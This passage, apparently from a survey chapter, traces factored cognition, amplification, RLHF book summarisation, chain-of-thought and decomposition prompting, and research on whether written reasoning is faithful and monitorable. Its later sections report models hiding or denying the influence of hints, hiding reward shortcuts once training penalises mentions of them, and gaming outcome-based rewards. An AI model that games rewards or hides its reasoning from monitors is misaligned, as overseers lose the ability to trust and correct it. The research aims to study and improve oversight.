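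Ought analysed 49 of these trees. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Judges who saw the full tree accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining their judgments after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances low. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended heavily on the rule. The chosen rule produced the correct answer for 69% of the claims, and two others that Ought tried did so for 59% and 55%.

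One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, and one was a college graduate. The second expert could not easily fit this into a short quotation, so the judges lacked the context they needed. Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but it had not tested either.

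### From factored evaluation to Elicit

Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before it published those results. It then built Elicit, at first a tool that helped forecasters write down probability distributions and track how their beliefs changed. Ought had not given up on the earlier ideas, though. In October 2020 it wrote that language models trained by imitation probably would not get far beyond human ability, and that going further would likely require "yet unproven approaches" such as factored cognition or debate.

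By then OpenAI had released GPT-3. Byun and Stuhlmüller, both of Ought, illustrate how it differs from GPT-2 with a prompt that gives two definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then the definition of "catalyst". GPT-2 continued with "A firestorm later", while GPT-3 produced the right word.

By early 2022, researchers used Elicit mainly to review scientific literature. Its programmers had divided a review into subtasks such as searching, summarising, classifying and extracting, assigned language models to them, and combined the results. For example, GPT-3 classified whether an abstract answered yes or no to the user's question, and another model identified randomised trials. Users could check which part of a paper an answer came from. Like factored cognition, Elicit used small steps that people could inspect, but it had no dishonest expert or tree of judges. Ought later described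 its approach as training language models by supervising the process of reasoning, not the outcome.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences

OpenAI began with the training step. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Paid labellers read four continuations of a text and picked the best. The researchers trained a second copy of GPT-2 to predict these choices, which gave them a reward model that could score any continuation. They then used reinforcement learning to train the first copy to write continuations with higher scores. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) presents the work as a step towards amplification and debate, since both need language.

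The full reward also contained a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the given text, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives y the probability π(y|x), the original model gives it ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from the text it originally produced. If training makes a continuation 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is about 4.6β. In one set of tasks, labellers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They therefore deliberately let pretraining supply part of the definition of a good answer.

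Training for style took only 5,000 human judgments, after which labellers preferred the new model to plain GPT-2 in 86% to 88% of comparisons. Training for summaries took 60,000, and the model learned to copy sentences from the source text. On news articles, only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries were new. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the researchers found no errors in 29 of 30, compared with 6 of 30 for plain GPT-2. But the labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, a preference the researchers did not share. OpenAI suspected that hurried labellers were choosing whatever they could see was copied, and that this had taught the model to copy.

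*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) improved the method with a larger and better set of comparisons. A model trained with these comparisons wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset. The posts were short enough for a labeller to read in full.

### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) extended the method to texts that labellers would not have time to read. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The small tasks used instead took less than a fiftieth of that time.

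A program, rather than a model, divides the book into passages, typically about 200 of around 600 tokens each. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries. The model then summarises these in groups of up to eight, and finally combines the two or three that remain into a summary of the whole book. It reads the book's original text only at the lowest level. Because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, the model also receives as many of the preceding summaries from the same depth of the tree as will fit in its input.

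Every task in this tree has the same form, so the model never has to learn how to split anything. Wu and colleagues trained it on one node at a time:

1. They chose a node, and the best current model produced the summaries below it.
2. Labellers wrote a summary of that input, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such summaries. This is called behavioural cloning.
3. Labellers compared two of the model's own summaries of the same input, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
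4. Reinforcement learning trained the summariser to earn a high reward, again with a penalty for drifting too far.

Training started with the passages at the beginning of each book, then added the first summary that combined them, and later moved on to the whole tree of summaries. Each node was rewarded separately, so if a poor summary of chapter 3 spoiled the summary of the book, the reward for the chapter 3 summary did not reflect that damage.

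Step 4 was worthwhile. On single passages, a smaller version of GPT-3 trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Labellers also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

The labellers judged each summary against its direct input, not against the book. Above the lowest level, this input consisted of the model's own summaries. If one of these named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. In the toy tasks of 2018, by contrast, H could look up single facts about the problem. Wu and colleagues wanted to let labellers consult the original text in a similar way, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They decided against it because the model could not take in enough text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers'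 job.

OpenAI tested whole summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a human summary according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). More than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out that he had been president.

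Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes in the earlier summaries carry over into the final one. Suppose each summary has an 80% chance of keeping an important fact. Four summaries in a row have to keep the fact for it to appear in the whole-book summary, so the chance that it does is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Some errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. The chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone does not. Better summaries at each node would not fix every such error, because a clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment may build through small details that no chapter summary has room for.

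More training at the higher levels unexpectedly did not help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the previous one. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed less when the input was less coherent, so poor lower summaries may have made the judgments higher up less reliable. Each round of training also changed the summaries the model would later receive, so its input always differed somewhat from what it had trained on.

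A side experiment added a question to the prompt at every node so that the tree would search the book for an answer. The final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries.

### The old and new training loops

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification in which the way of splitting the task is fixed and training begins at the lowest level.

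| Step | Toy tasks, 2018 | Books, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | GPT-3 |
| Splitting the task | H, and then H′, which imitates H | A fixed program |
| Answering subquestions | X | The summariser |
| Combining the answers | H, and then H′ | The same summariser |
| Outside help | 6,000 to 24,000 calls to a program that stood in for H | About 100,000 written summaries and comparisons from people |
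| Order of training | All levels together, on problems of increasing size | The lowest level first, then higher ones |
| Distillation | X learns to answer in one step | None, so each new book needs the whole tree |

Unlike X, GPT-3 could already read and write English before it was trained to summarise, though it was not very good at summarising. The first demonstrations only had to show it what kind of text the labellers wanted, and they replaced the long part of the curriculum that would have led from random symbols to sentences. Wu and colleagues still trained the levels in order, but their reason was that there is little point in asking a person to judge a summary of summaries until the lower-level summaries make sense.

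The division between X and H′ also disappeared. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but a single model worked better. A single model is also simpler, and what it learns about one level can help it at another. But its weaknesses, such as often confusing one character with another, can appear at every level.

The book experiment left out distillation, so it tested only half of iterated amplification. It showed that a model's work on small tasks can help people give feedback on a large one. The summariser improved because people wrote and compared summaries, whereas X had improved by learning from the answers of its amplified version. To add distillation, Wu and colleagues would have needed a model that could take in an entire book at once. Distillation would also have saved little computation, since most of it goes into summarising the 200 or so passages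 at the lowest level.

The source of the model's goals changed as well. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, the model X learns the human H's values along with the skill. They contrasted this with training a capable agent to maximise an already specified reward. A pretrained model is competent before anyone trains it to do what they want. An accident during the GPT-2 experiments shows that such a model can stay fluent while learning the wrong goal. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty while the researchers were asleep. OpenAI reports that the model still wrote natural English but learned to produce sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate lowest.

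Pretraining also gives each node knowledge that its input does not contain. One of the test books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and the model's summary included characters who appear only in the trilogy. When Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, the model still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort. Without seeing any summary, GPT-3 could answer a standard set of questions about books and films about as well as the best existing systems. A worker in factored cognition is supposed to know little beyond the task at hand. When the worker is a pretrained model, a correct statement in the final summary may come from the pretraining data, and a person who traces the statement back down the tree may find no passage that supports it.

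## Splitting a task into steps by prompting

The book summariser used a fixed program to split its task, and it learned to do the pieces from human summaries and comparisons. By 2022, researchers could put a few worked examples in a language model's prompt to get it to split some tasks itself and then work through the pieces.

### Room to work

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to give the result of a long calculation straight away, the whole calculation must fit into that amount. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) let models write intermediate results first, in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 makes 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then gives 86. It can read the carried 1 back from its own text in the second step.

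Most of their experiments still involved fine-tuning. They trained models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. With a scratchpad, the larger models learned to add and began to generalize to nine and ten digits, while even the largest model failed without one. Prompting alone also helped somewhat. Given four worked examples and no further training, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one.

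In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) dropped the training and put worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written in ordinary sentences. Their usual prompt for maths problems contained eight questions, each with a short chain of thought before the answer. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and Google PaLM models they tried.

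The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from a large model and found that 46% of the chains were almost correct, with errors such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step. Amplification, similarly, can only work if whoever answers the smallest questions usually gets them right.

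Chain of thought also struggled with problems longer than the examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used two stages instead. The model first breaks a problem into a list of easier ones, following examples in the prompt. It then solves these in order, and each new prompt includes the earlier answers. One task was to join the last letters of several words. Given "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the "g" from "learning". The examples in the prompts had at most three words. On lists of twelve words, this method was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for chain of thought and 0% when the model gave only the answer. On SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, it scored 99.7%, compared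 with 16.2% for chain of thought.

Both tasks are easy to split. On GSM8K the new method only raised the score from 60.87% to 62.39%, although it helped more on problems that needed five or more steps (from 39.07% to 45.23%). Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed if a person supplied the right split. They remarked that finding such a split essentially solves the problem. This fits poorly with the 2018 hope that splitting would be easier to learn than solving. The skill also didn't transfer well. Examples of splitting maths problems did not help a model break down a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

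### Cascades of calls

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, put these methods into one mathematical form. A cascade is a program that makes one or more calls to language models and treats each piece of text they produce as a random variable. For a question Q, some written reasoning T and an answer A, the chance of an answer is

p(A|Q) = Σ_T p(T|Q) p(A|Q, T)

The sum runs over every chain of reasoning the model might write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Suppose a model sets up a problem soundly half the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, it sets up the problem badly and answers correctly with probability 0.1. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%.

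There are too many possible texts to add up, so most methods use one likely chain. Another method, called self-consistency, samples many chains and takes the most common answer. In the example, this would help if the bad chains led to different wrong answers, but not if they all led to the same one.

A verifier is a model that judges whether the reasoning is valid. If V = 1 means that it approves, the formula becomes

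p(A|Q, V=1) ∝ Σ_T p(T|Q) p(V=1|Q, T) p(A|Q, T)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If the verifier approves 90% of the sound chains and 20% of the bad ones, accuracy among approved answers rises to (0.405 + 0.01) / 0.55, or about 75%. If it approves both kinds equally often, accuracy stays at 50%. With longer chains, Dohan and colleagues attach a verifier to each step. This works only if the verifier can recognise bad reasoning, which is the original oversight problem on a smaller scale.

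In the same scheme, the program can call a tool such as a calculator or a web browser instead of a model, and add the result to the text given to later model calls. Ought's 2019 system, in which GPT-2 wrote subquestions and Google answered them, was a cascade in this sense.

### One context or many

A chain of thought differs from factored cognition in what each step can see. In a chain, the model writes step t with the question and all earlier steps in view, so the step has probability p(T_t | Q, T_1, …, T_{t−1}). In factored cognition, a worker who receives subquestion q_i knows nothing else. In the same notation, with sums over all possible subquestions and subanswers,

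p(A|Q) = Σ p(q_1, …, q_n | Q) × p(a_1|q_1) × … × p(a_n|q_n) × p(A | Q, q_1, a_1, …, q_n, a_n)

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares a version that writes all the subquestions and answers in one call with a factored version that answers each subquestion in a new context. In the factored version, the original question, Q, affects the subanswers only through the wording of the subquestions. In the transit example, a model that can see that the city is comparing a metro with buses might fit its estimate of tunnel costs to the plan it already favours, without saying so. Factoring avoids this by showing the model only a question about tunnel costs, so it has no plan to favour. Least-to-most prompting also makes separate calls, but it is closer to a chain because it passes earlier answers to later calls.

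Separate calls also give better evidence of what caused an answer. If a second call receives the written reasoning and nothing else that would let it solve the task directly, its answer must have come through that reasoning. When a single call writes both the reasoning and the answer, the answer may not depend on the reasoning, which raises the problem of faithfulness. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out a separate problem, that scratchpads preserve intermediate results without checking that each one follows from the last.

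### GPT-3 does arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, tested factored cognition on arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it. The first task was to evaluate nested expressions from the inside out:

(3 × 4 + 5) × 2 − 1 = (12 + 5) × 2 − 1 = 17 × 2 − 1 = 34 − 1 = 33

The prompt's ten examples showed every line of working in the stepwise version, but only the expression and the result in the direct version. Because the task is a single chain of steps, it tests splitting the work but not isolating the pieces.

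The second task was closer to factored cognition. EleutherAI defined a function f by simple arithmetic, a function g by two calls to f, and a function h by two calls to g. To find h(1), GPT-3 first listed the values of g it needed. The program queried each value separately, which led to further queries for values of f. Other queries then combined the results.

| Depth | Nested, stepwise | Nested, direct | Nested, direct with padding | Branching, factored | Branching, direct |
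|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

A stepwise answer is longer, so GPT-3 does more computation before it reaches the result, and that alone might have helped. To test this, EleutherAI added spaces before the equals sign of the direct version until it was as long as the stepwise one. Accuracy fell slightly, as the padding column shows. In a similar test by Wei and colleagues, the model wrote a row of dots before answering and scored about the same as with no reasoning. For these models, the content of the steps mattered more than their length.

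Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly. Errors compound as in the book summaries. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability pⁿ. The nested expressions did worse than this formula suggests. If each level added the same number of equally hard steps, it would multiply accuracy by the same factor, but the second level cut accuracy to 59% of its first-level value, and the third cut it to 44% of its second-level value. EleutherAI found that the share of incorrect steps also rose with depth, from 34% to 80%, and suspected that the steps had become too hard. More answers were also malformed, often with unbalanced brackets.

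Accuracy on the branching problems fell more slowly with depth than it would have if errors were independent. If depth 1 is one function evaluation, depth 2 takes three and depth 3 takes seven. With an independent 22% chance of getting each evaluation right, accuracy would be about 1% at depth 2 and almost zero at depth 3. The measured accuracy was 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3, which suggests that errors clustered, probably because some functions had easier numbers than others.

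The low scores may also reflect a faulty prompt. In the examples EleutherAI published for combining results, one line gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44, and another turns 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 into 35 + 38. If GPT-3 received these examples, they taught it to ignore the subanswers and miscalculate.

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, scoring between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without worked solutions in the prompt. EleutherAI pointed out that the written solutions leave out the hard part, such as realising that a problem calls for distance = speed × time. The model could copy the form of the solutions, but it still had to do the hard part in a single step.

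### Recipes for question-answering

The *Factored Cognition Primer* turned the ideas from 2018 into short Python programs, which Ought calls recipes. With one word on the command line, a reader can choose to have GPT-3 answer every question, answer the questions themselves, or edit GPT-3's suggestions.

Ought's *One-step amplification* starts with the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" GPT-3 writes subquestions, such as what creatine is and what side effects it has on cognition, and answers them in separate calls. A final call answers the original question with these subanswers as background. Asked directly, GPT-3 said that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. Given the subanswers, it said that results are mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect. The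 second answer is more cautious, but Ought doesn't score either one. All the background came from GPT-3, so a subanswer could just as easily introduce a false claim.

Ought's *Recursive amplification* adds a setting for depth, the number of levels of subquestions. At depth 0 the model answers the question directly. At depth 1 it first receives answers to subquestions, and at depth 2 those subquestions have subquestions of their own. If the model splits each question into five, depth 2 takes 31 calls to answer questions and six to write subquestions. The recipe's prompt for answering a subquestion leaves out the question it is meant to help with. Adding that context is left as an exercise, and it might improve the answers but would also make the workers less isolated.

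The same model writes the subquestions, answers them and combines the results, and it is not trained for any of these roles. This is the amplification step of the 2018 scheme without distillation, so repeating it does not change the model.

Correct subanswers don't ensure a correct final answer either. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Press and others that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered all of their subquestions correctly.

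Reppert and colleagues, all at Ought, improved recipes for Elicit, its research assistant, in a repeating cycle. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, and looks through a record of every call to find where it failed. The developer then changes the failing step, perhaps by splitting it further or rewriting its prompt, and runs the test again. The baseline picked the single paragraph that seemed most relevant and answered from it. These are the scores on papers held back for testing:

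| Task | Baseline | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, though the placebo descriptions came from only 20 trials. It is less clear what caused the gains. The developers wrote two procedures for the first task. One followed their own way of reading a paper by identifying the groups in the trial and checking whether any had received a placebo. The other asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers, and it produced almost all of the improvement. A rule that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well, scoring 94%,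 but it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

On the question of how well participants followed the treatment, better paragraph selection raised the score from 53% to 61%, and adding examples of good answers raised it to 70%. These recipes worked mainly by giving GPT-3 the right text and clear example answers, and less by dividing a hard inference into easier ones. The developers also had the correct answers throughout, so their cycle shows how to repair a recipe when someone can tell that it has failed. That is an easier problem than the one amplification was meant to solve.

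### Whether hard problems can be split

In all these experiments, either the task had an obvious split or a developer found one. A tree of workers needs much more, because the problem has to divide into pieces and most of those pieces have to divide again. One difficult piece that cannot be divided can hold up everything above it. In 2022, alignment researchers publicly debated whether such repeated division is realistic.

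The sceptics drew their evidence from ordinary workplaces. People working on a complicated design talk constantly, because the best solution to a problem in one part often lies in another. In the transit example, engineers might avoid a bad stretch of ground by moving a station, which would change the ridership estimate and perhaps the case for building a metro. A worker who sees only the tunnel has no reason to suggest moving the station. Using more workers with less time each makes such solutions harder to find, because fewer of them know enough to notice how the parts are connected.

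Ought had run an experiment that seemed to support this. People took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each, leaving notes for the next person. According to one participant, people spent most of their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

Defenders replied that a tree of AI workers differs from a company. They repeated Christiano and colleagues' point that copies of one model have no conflicting interests, and added that extra coordinators cost little. The participants in the relay had no agreed method for dividing the work, but designers could develop a good one once and use it at every node. Size might also matter, because if each agent asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, and nobody has experience of what an organisation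 that large could do.

The point about interests is the weakest of these replies. Small companies in which nearly everyone wants the same outcome still have trouble coordinating, because workers can share a goal without knowing what the others know. The size of the tree could also hurt. In an enormous tree, a worker may return a false but alarming message and ask for it to reach the top. If it is persuasive, well-meaning workers at each level will pass it on, and the larger the tree, the more persuasive the worst such message is likely to be.

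The argument about method is harder to dismiss, because Zhou and colleagues' model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed once it was given a good split. Bad splits therefore explain some failures. But a person had to find the good splits, and the problems were school-level maths. The evidence from 2022 does not show that a model or a person can find a good split for a transit plan.

### Recursion and proof checkers

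Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually design and repair their own decompositions while working on a task. Recursive language models, introduced in 2025, are a step toward this. The program keeps a long text outside the prompt, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into parts and call a model on each part, then uses the results. This resembles the Primer's recursion, but the model chooses how to split the text after looking at it, whereas the book summariser followed a fixed plan.

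Mathematics offers a much larger test. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is about 15,000 pages long. If a team of agents can turn a long published proof like this one into a form that a computer can check, the broad claim that AI workers cannot divide a huge intellectual task is false.

Success at such a task is weaker evidence for factored cognition in general, because mathematicians have already divided a published proof into lemmas, smaller results with exact statements. An agent that relies on a lemma needs to know its statement but not its proof, whereas few subquestions about a city's transport are that self-contained.

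A proof checker also keeps errors from accumulating. The program checks that each step follows from the ones before, so an agent can discard a bad step and try again. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, the whole proof has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 1 in 38,000. With a checker, the agent completes a correct proof after trying about 111 steps on average. In Dohan and colleagues' terms, the checker is a verifier that never approves a bad step.

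The checker also removes most of the need to trust the agents, since even a careless or deceptive agent could not get a false lemma accepted. People only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which takes far less work than reading 15,000 pages. Amplification and debate are meant for questions that have no such checker. A city can check the sums in a transit plan by computer, but not whether the planners asked the right subquestions or gave enough weight to the people who would lose their bus.

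## Whether the written steps are the steps the model uses

Splitting a task into steps leaves a record that people can read. If a model recommends the metro, the city's planners can find the tunnel cost it used and compare it with costs elsewhere. But the comparison helps them judge the recommendation only if the model relied on what it wrote.

### Supervising the process

Ought (2022) made the safety case for visible steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers build a process-based system by splitting the task in a way people understand, and they supervise its reasoning steps directly. They train an outcome-based system as a whole and supervise only its final results. A process-based system for answering questions might use one model to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarise them, each trained on human examples of its task. An outcome-based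 system would be a single network trained on questions and answers. OpenAI's WebGPT falls in between, because it splits up the work but learns to write whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers.

Ought gives two reasons to supervise the process rather than the outcomes. The first is that many important tasks have no outcomes to learn from, or only very late ones, as with the transit plan. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The second is that a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measure, for example by tampering with sensors. Supervising each step avoids this, and Ought calls the result "safety by construction".

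The argument has three premises:

1. The model writes down the steps by which it reaches its answer.
2. People can check each step.
3. The answer depends on the written steps, and on nothing important that is missing from them.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Ought itself acknowledges that neural networks always learn partly from outcomes, since training gives each layer whatever weights make the whole network perform well. A network can therefore learn to write sensible steps and still reach its answer another way.

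### Two tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe a model's real reasoning to compare it with the written version, so they change something and look at the effect on the answer. Two kinds of test from 2023 are still standard.

Turpin and colleagues added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as worked examples in which the correct choice is always A, or a user's suggested answer. If the model then switches to the favoured answer and its reasoning never mentions the feature, the reasoning has left out something that affected the result. They also found that models justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

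*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a planner who leans towards the metro after hearing the mayor's opinion may still work from the cost figures she writes down, so her notes would be incomplete but not invented. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but a supervisor who read her notes still wouldn't know that the mayor's opinion had influenced her.

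The second kind of test changes the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, it may not have needed the rest. They also inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer changed. Sometimes the model clearly followed its reasoning. When a mistake led to a result that was not among the answer options, the model often chose the closest one.

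An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the written steps, or it may have corrected the mistake in a later one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rules out a later correction by deleting every step after the corrupted one. It also examines how the model's internal states change from step to step. A changed answer shows that the written steps mattered, but other things may have influenced the answer too, so the planted hints are still needed.

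### Subquestions in separate contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of test to compare three ways of writing out reasoning. They gave an assistant with the same base model as Claude 1.3 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. Some questions required combining facts, and others covered elementary science or common misconceptions.

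In the first method, chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single call. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, it still makes a single call but writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers. The third method, factored decomposition, works in stages:

1. The model lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers of others.
2. The program sends each subquestion that can stand alone to a new context, where the model sees neither the original question nor the other subquestions.
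3. The model receives the answers, fills them into the remaining subquestions, and drops or edits any that need it. Stages 2 and 3 repeat until it signals that it has enough information.
4. A final call receives the original question and all the subquestions with their answers, and chooses an option.

To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model generates questions about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

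The call that looks up The Shins doesn't include the user's opinion, so the opinion can't affect it, but it can still influence the choice of subquestions and the final call. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also expected the model to ignore less of its reasoning, because a later subquestion often contains the answer to an earlier one and the connection between them is explicit.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
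|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The sensitivity score in the second row would be zero if removing all of the model's reasoning never changed its answer, so a higher score suggests that the model relies more on its reasoning. The methods differ little in the last row, and the researchers attribute the small gain to noise.

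The results for inserted mistakes and suggested answers seem to have different causes. Writing the reasoning as subquestions tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake, and separate contexts added only five more percentage points. With a suggested answer, the subquestion format alone increased the bias, and only separate contexts reduced it. A model with the user's opinion in its context can apparently write biased subquestions as easily as biased steps.

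Chain of thought did not reduce the effect of the suggestion either. When the model saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, its accuracy was 79.7%, and a wrong suggestion lowered it by 16.6 points, less than with chain of thought. Subtracting each loss from the original accuracy gives about 63% for direct answers, 65% for chain of thought, 57% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 73% for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition was the least accurate of the three reasoning methods on neutral questions but the most accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer.

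On the elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for direct answers with examples. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without context, got no useful answer, and repeated them without fixing them. In other cases the subanswers supported more than one option. The model could still choose correctly, but the reason for its choice did not appear in the text.

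Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, on questions that take few steps, and they acknowledge that their measures can't be compared with the model's real reasoning. Their results are good evidence that separate contexts reduce one kind of hidden influence, but don't show how much other hidden influence remains.

### Pressure on the written reasoning

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, have also failed the hint test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where these models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when they had demonstrably used the hint to answer. This is more serious than omitting the hint, because the written reasoning contains a false statement about what affected the answer.

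Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even when it is incomplete. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. The monitor is often another model that reads the system's actions, its reasoning or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it.

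In its October 2026 safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google estimated what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning, using a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Google looked at shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility", mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google treats as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

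If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have increased from 11 to about 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

The result complicates process supervision, because rewarding steps that look good to a supervisor also puts optimization pressure on the text. Separate contexts may reduce the problem. A model writing a single chain of thought can leave out a fact and still use it later, but in factored decomposition, a fact that one call leaves out is missing from the next call unless the model already knows it or can work it out. The Google run did not test whether separate contexts help.

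Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to retain as much information as possible about its output in its reasoning. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what any particular monitor looks for. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and on three benchmarks it improved predictions of ordinary models' safety-related behaviour. However, text can predict an output well without having caused it, so these results support the third premise only indirectly.

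### Reasoning without written steps

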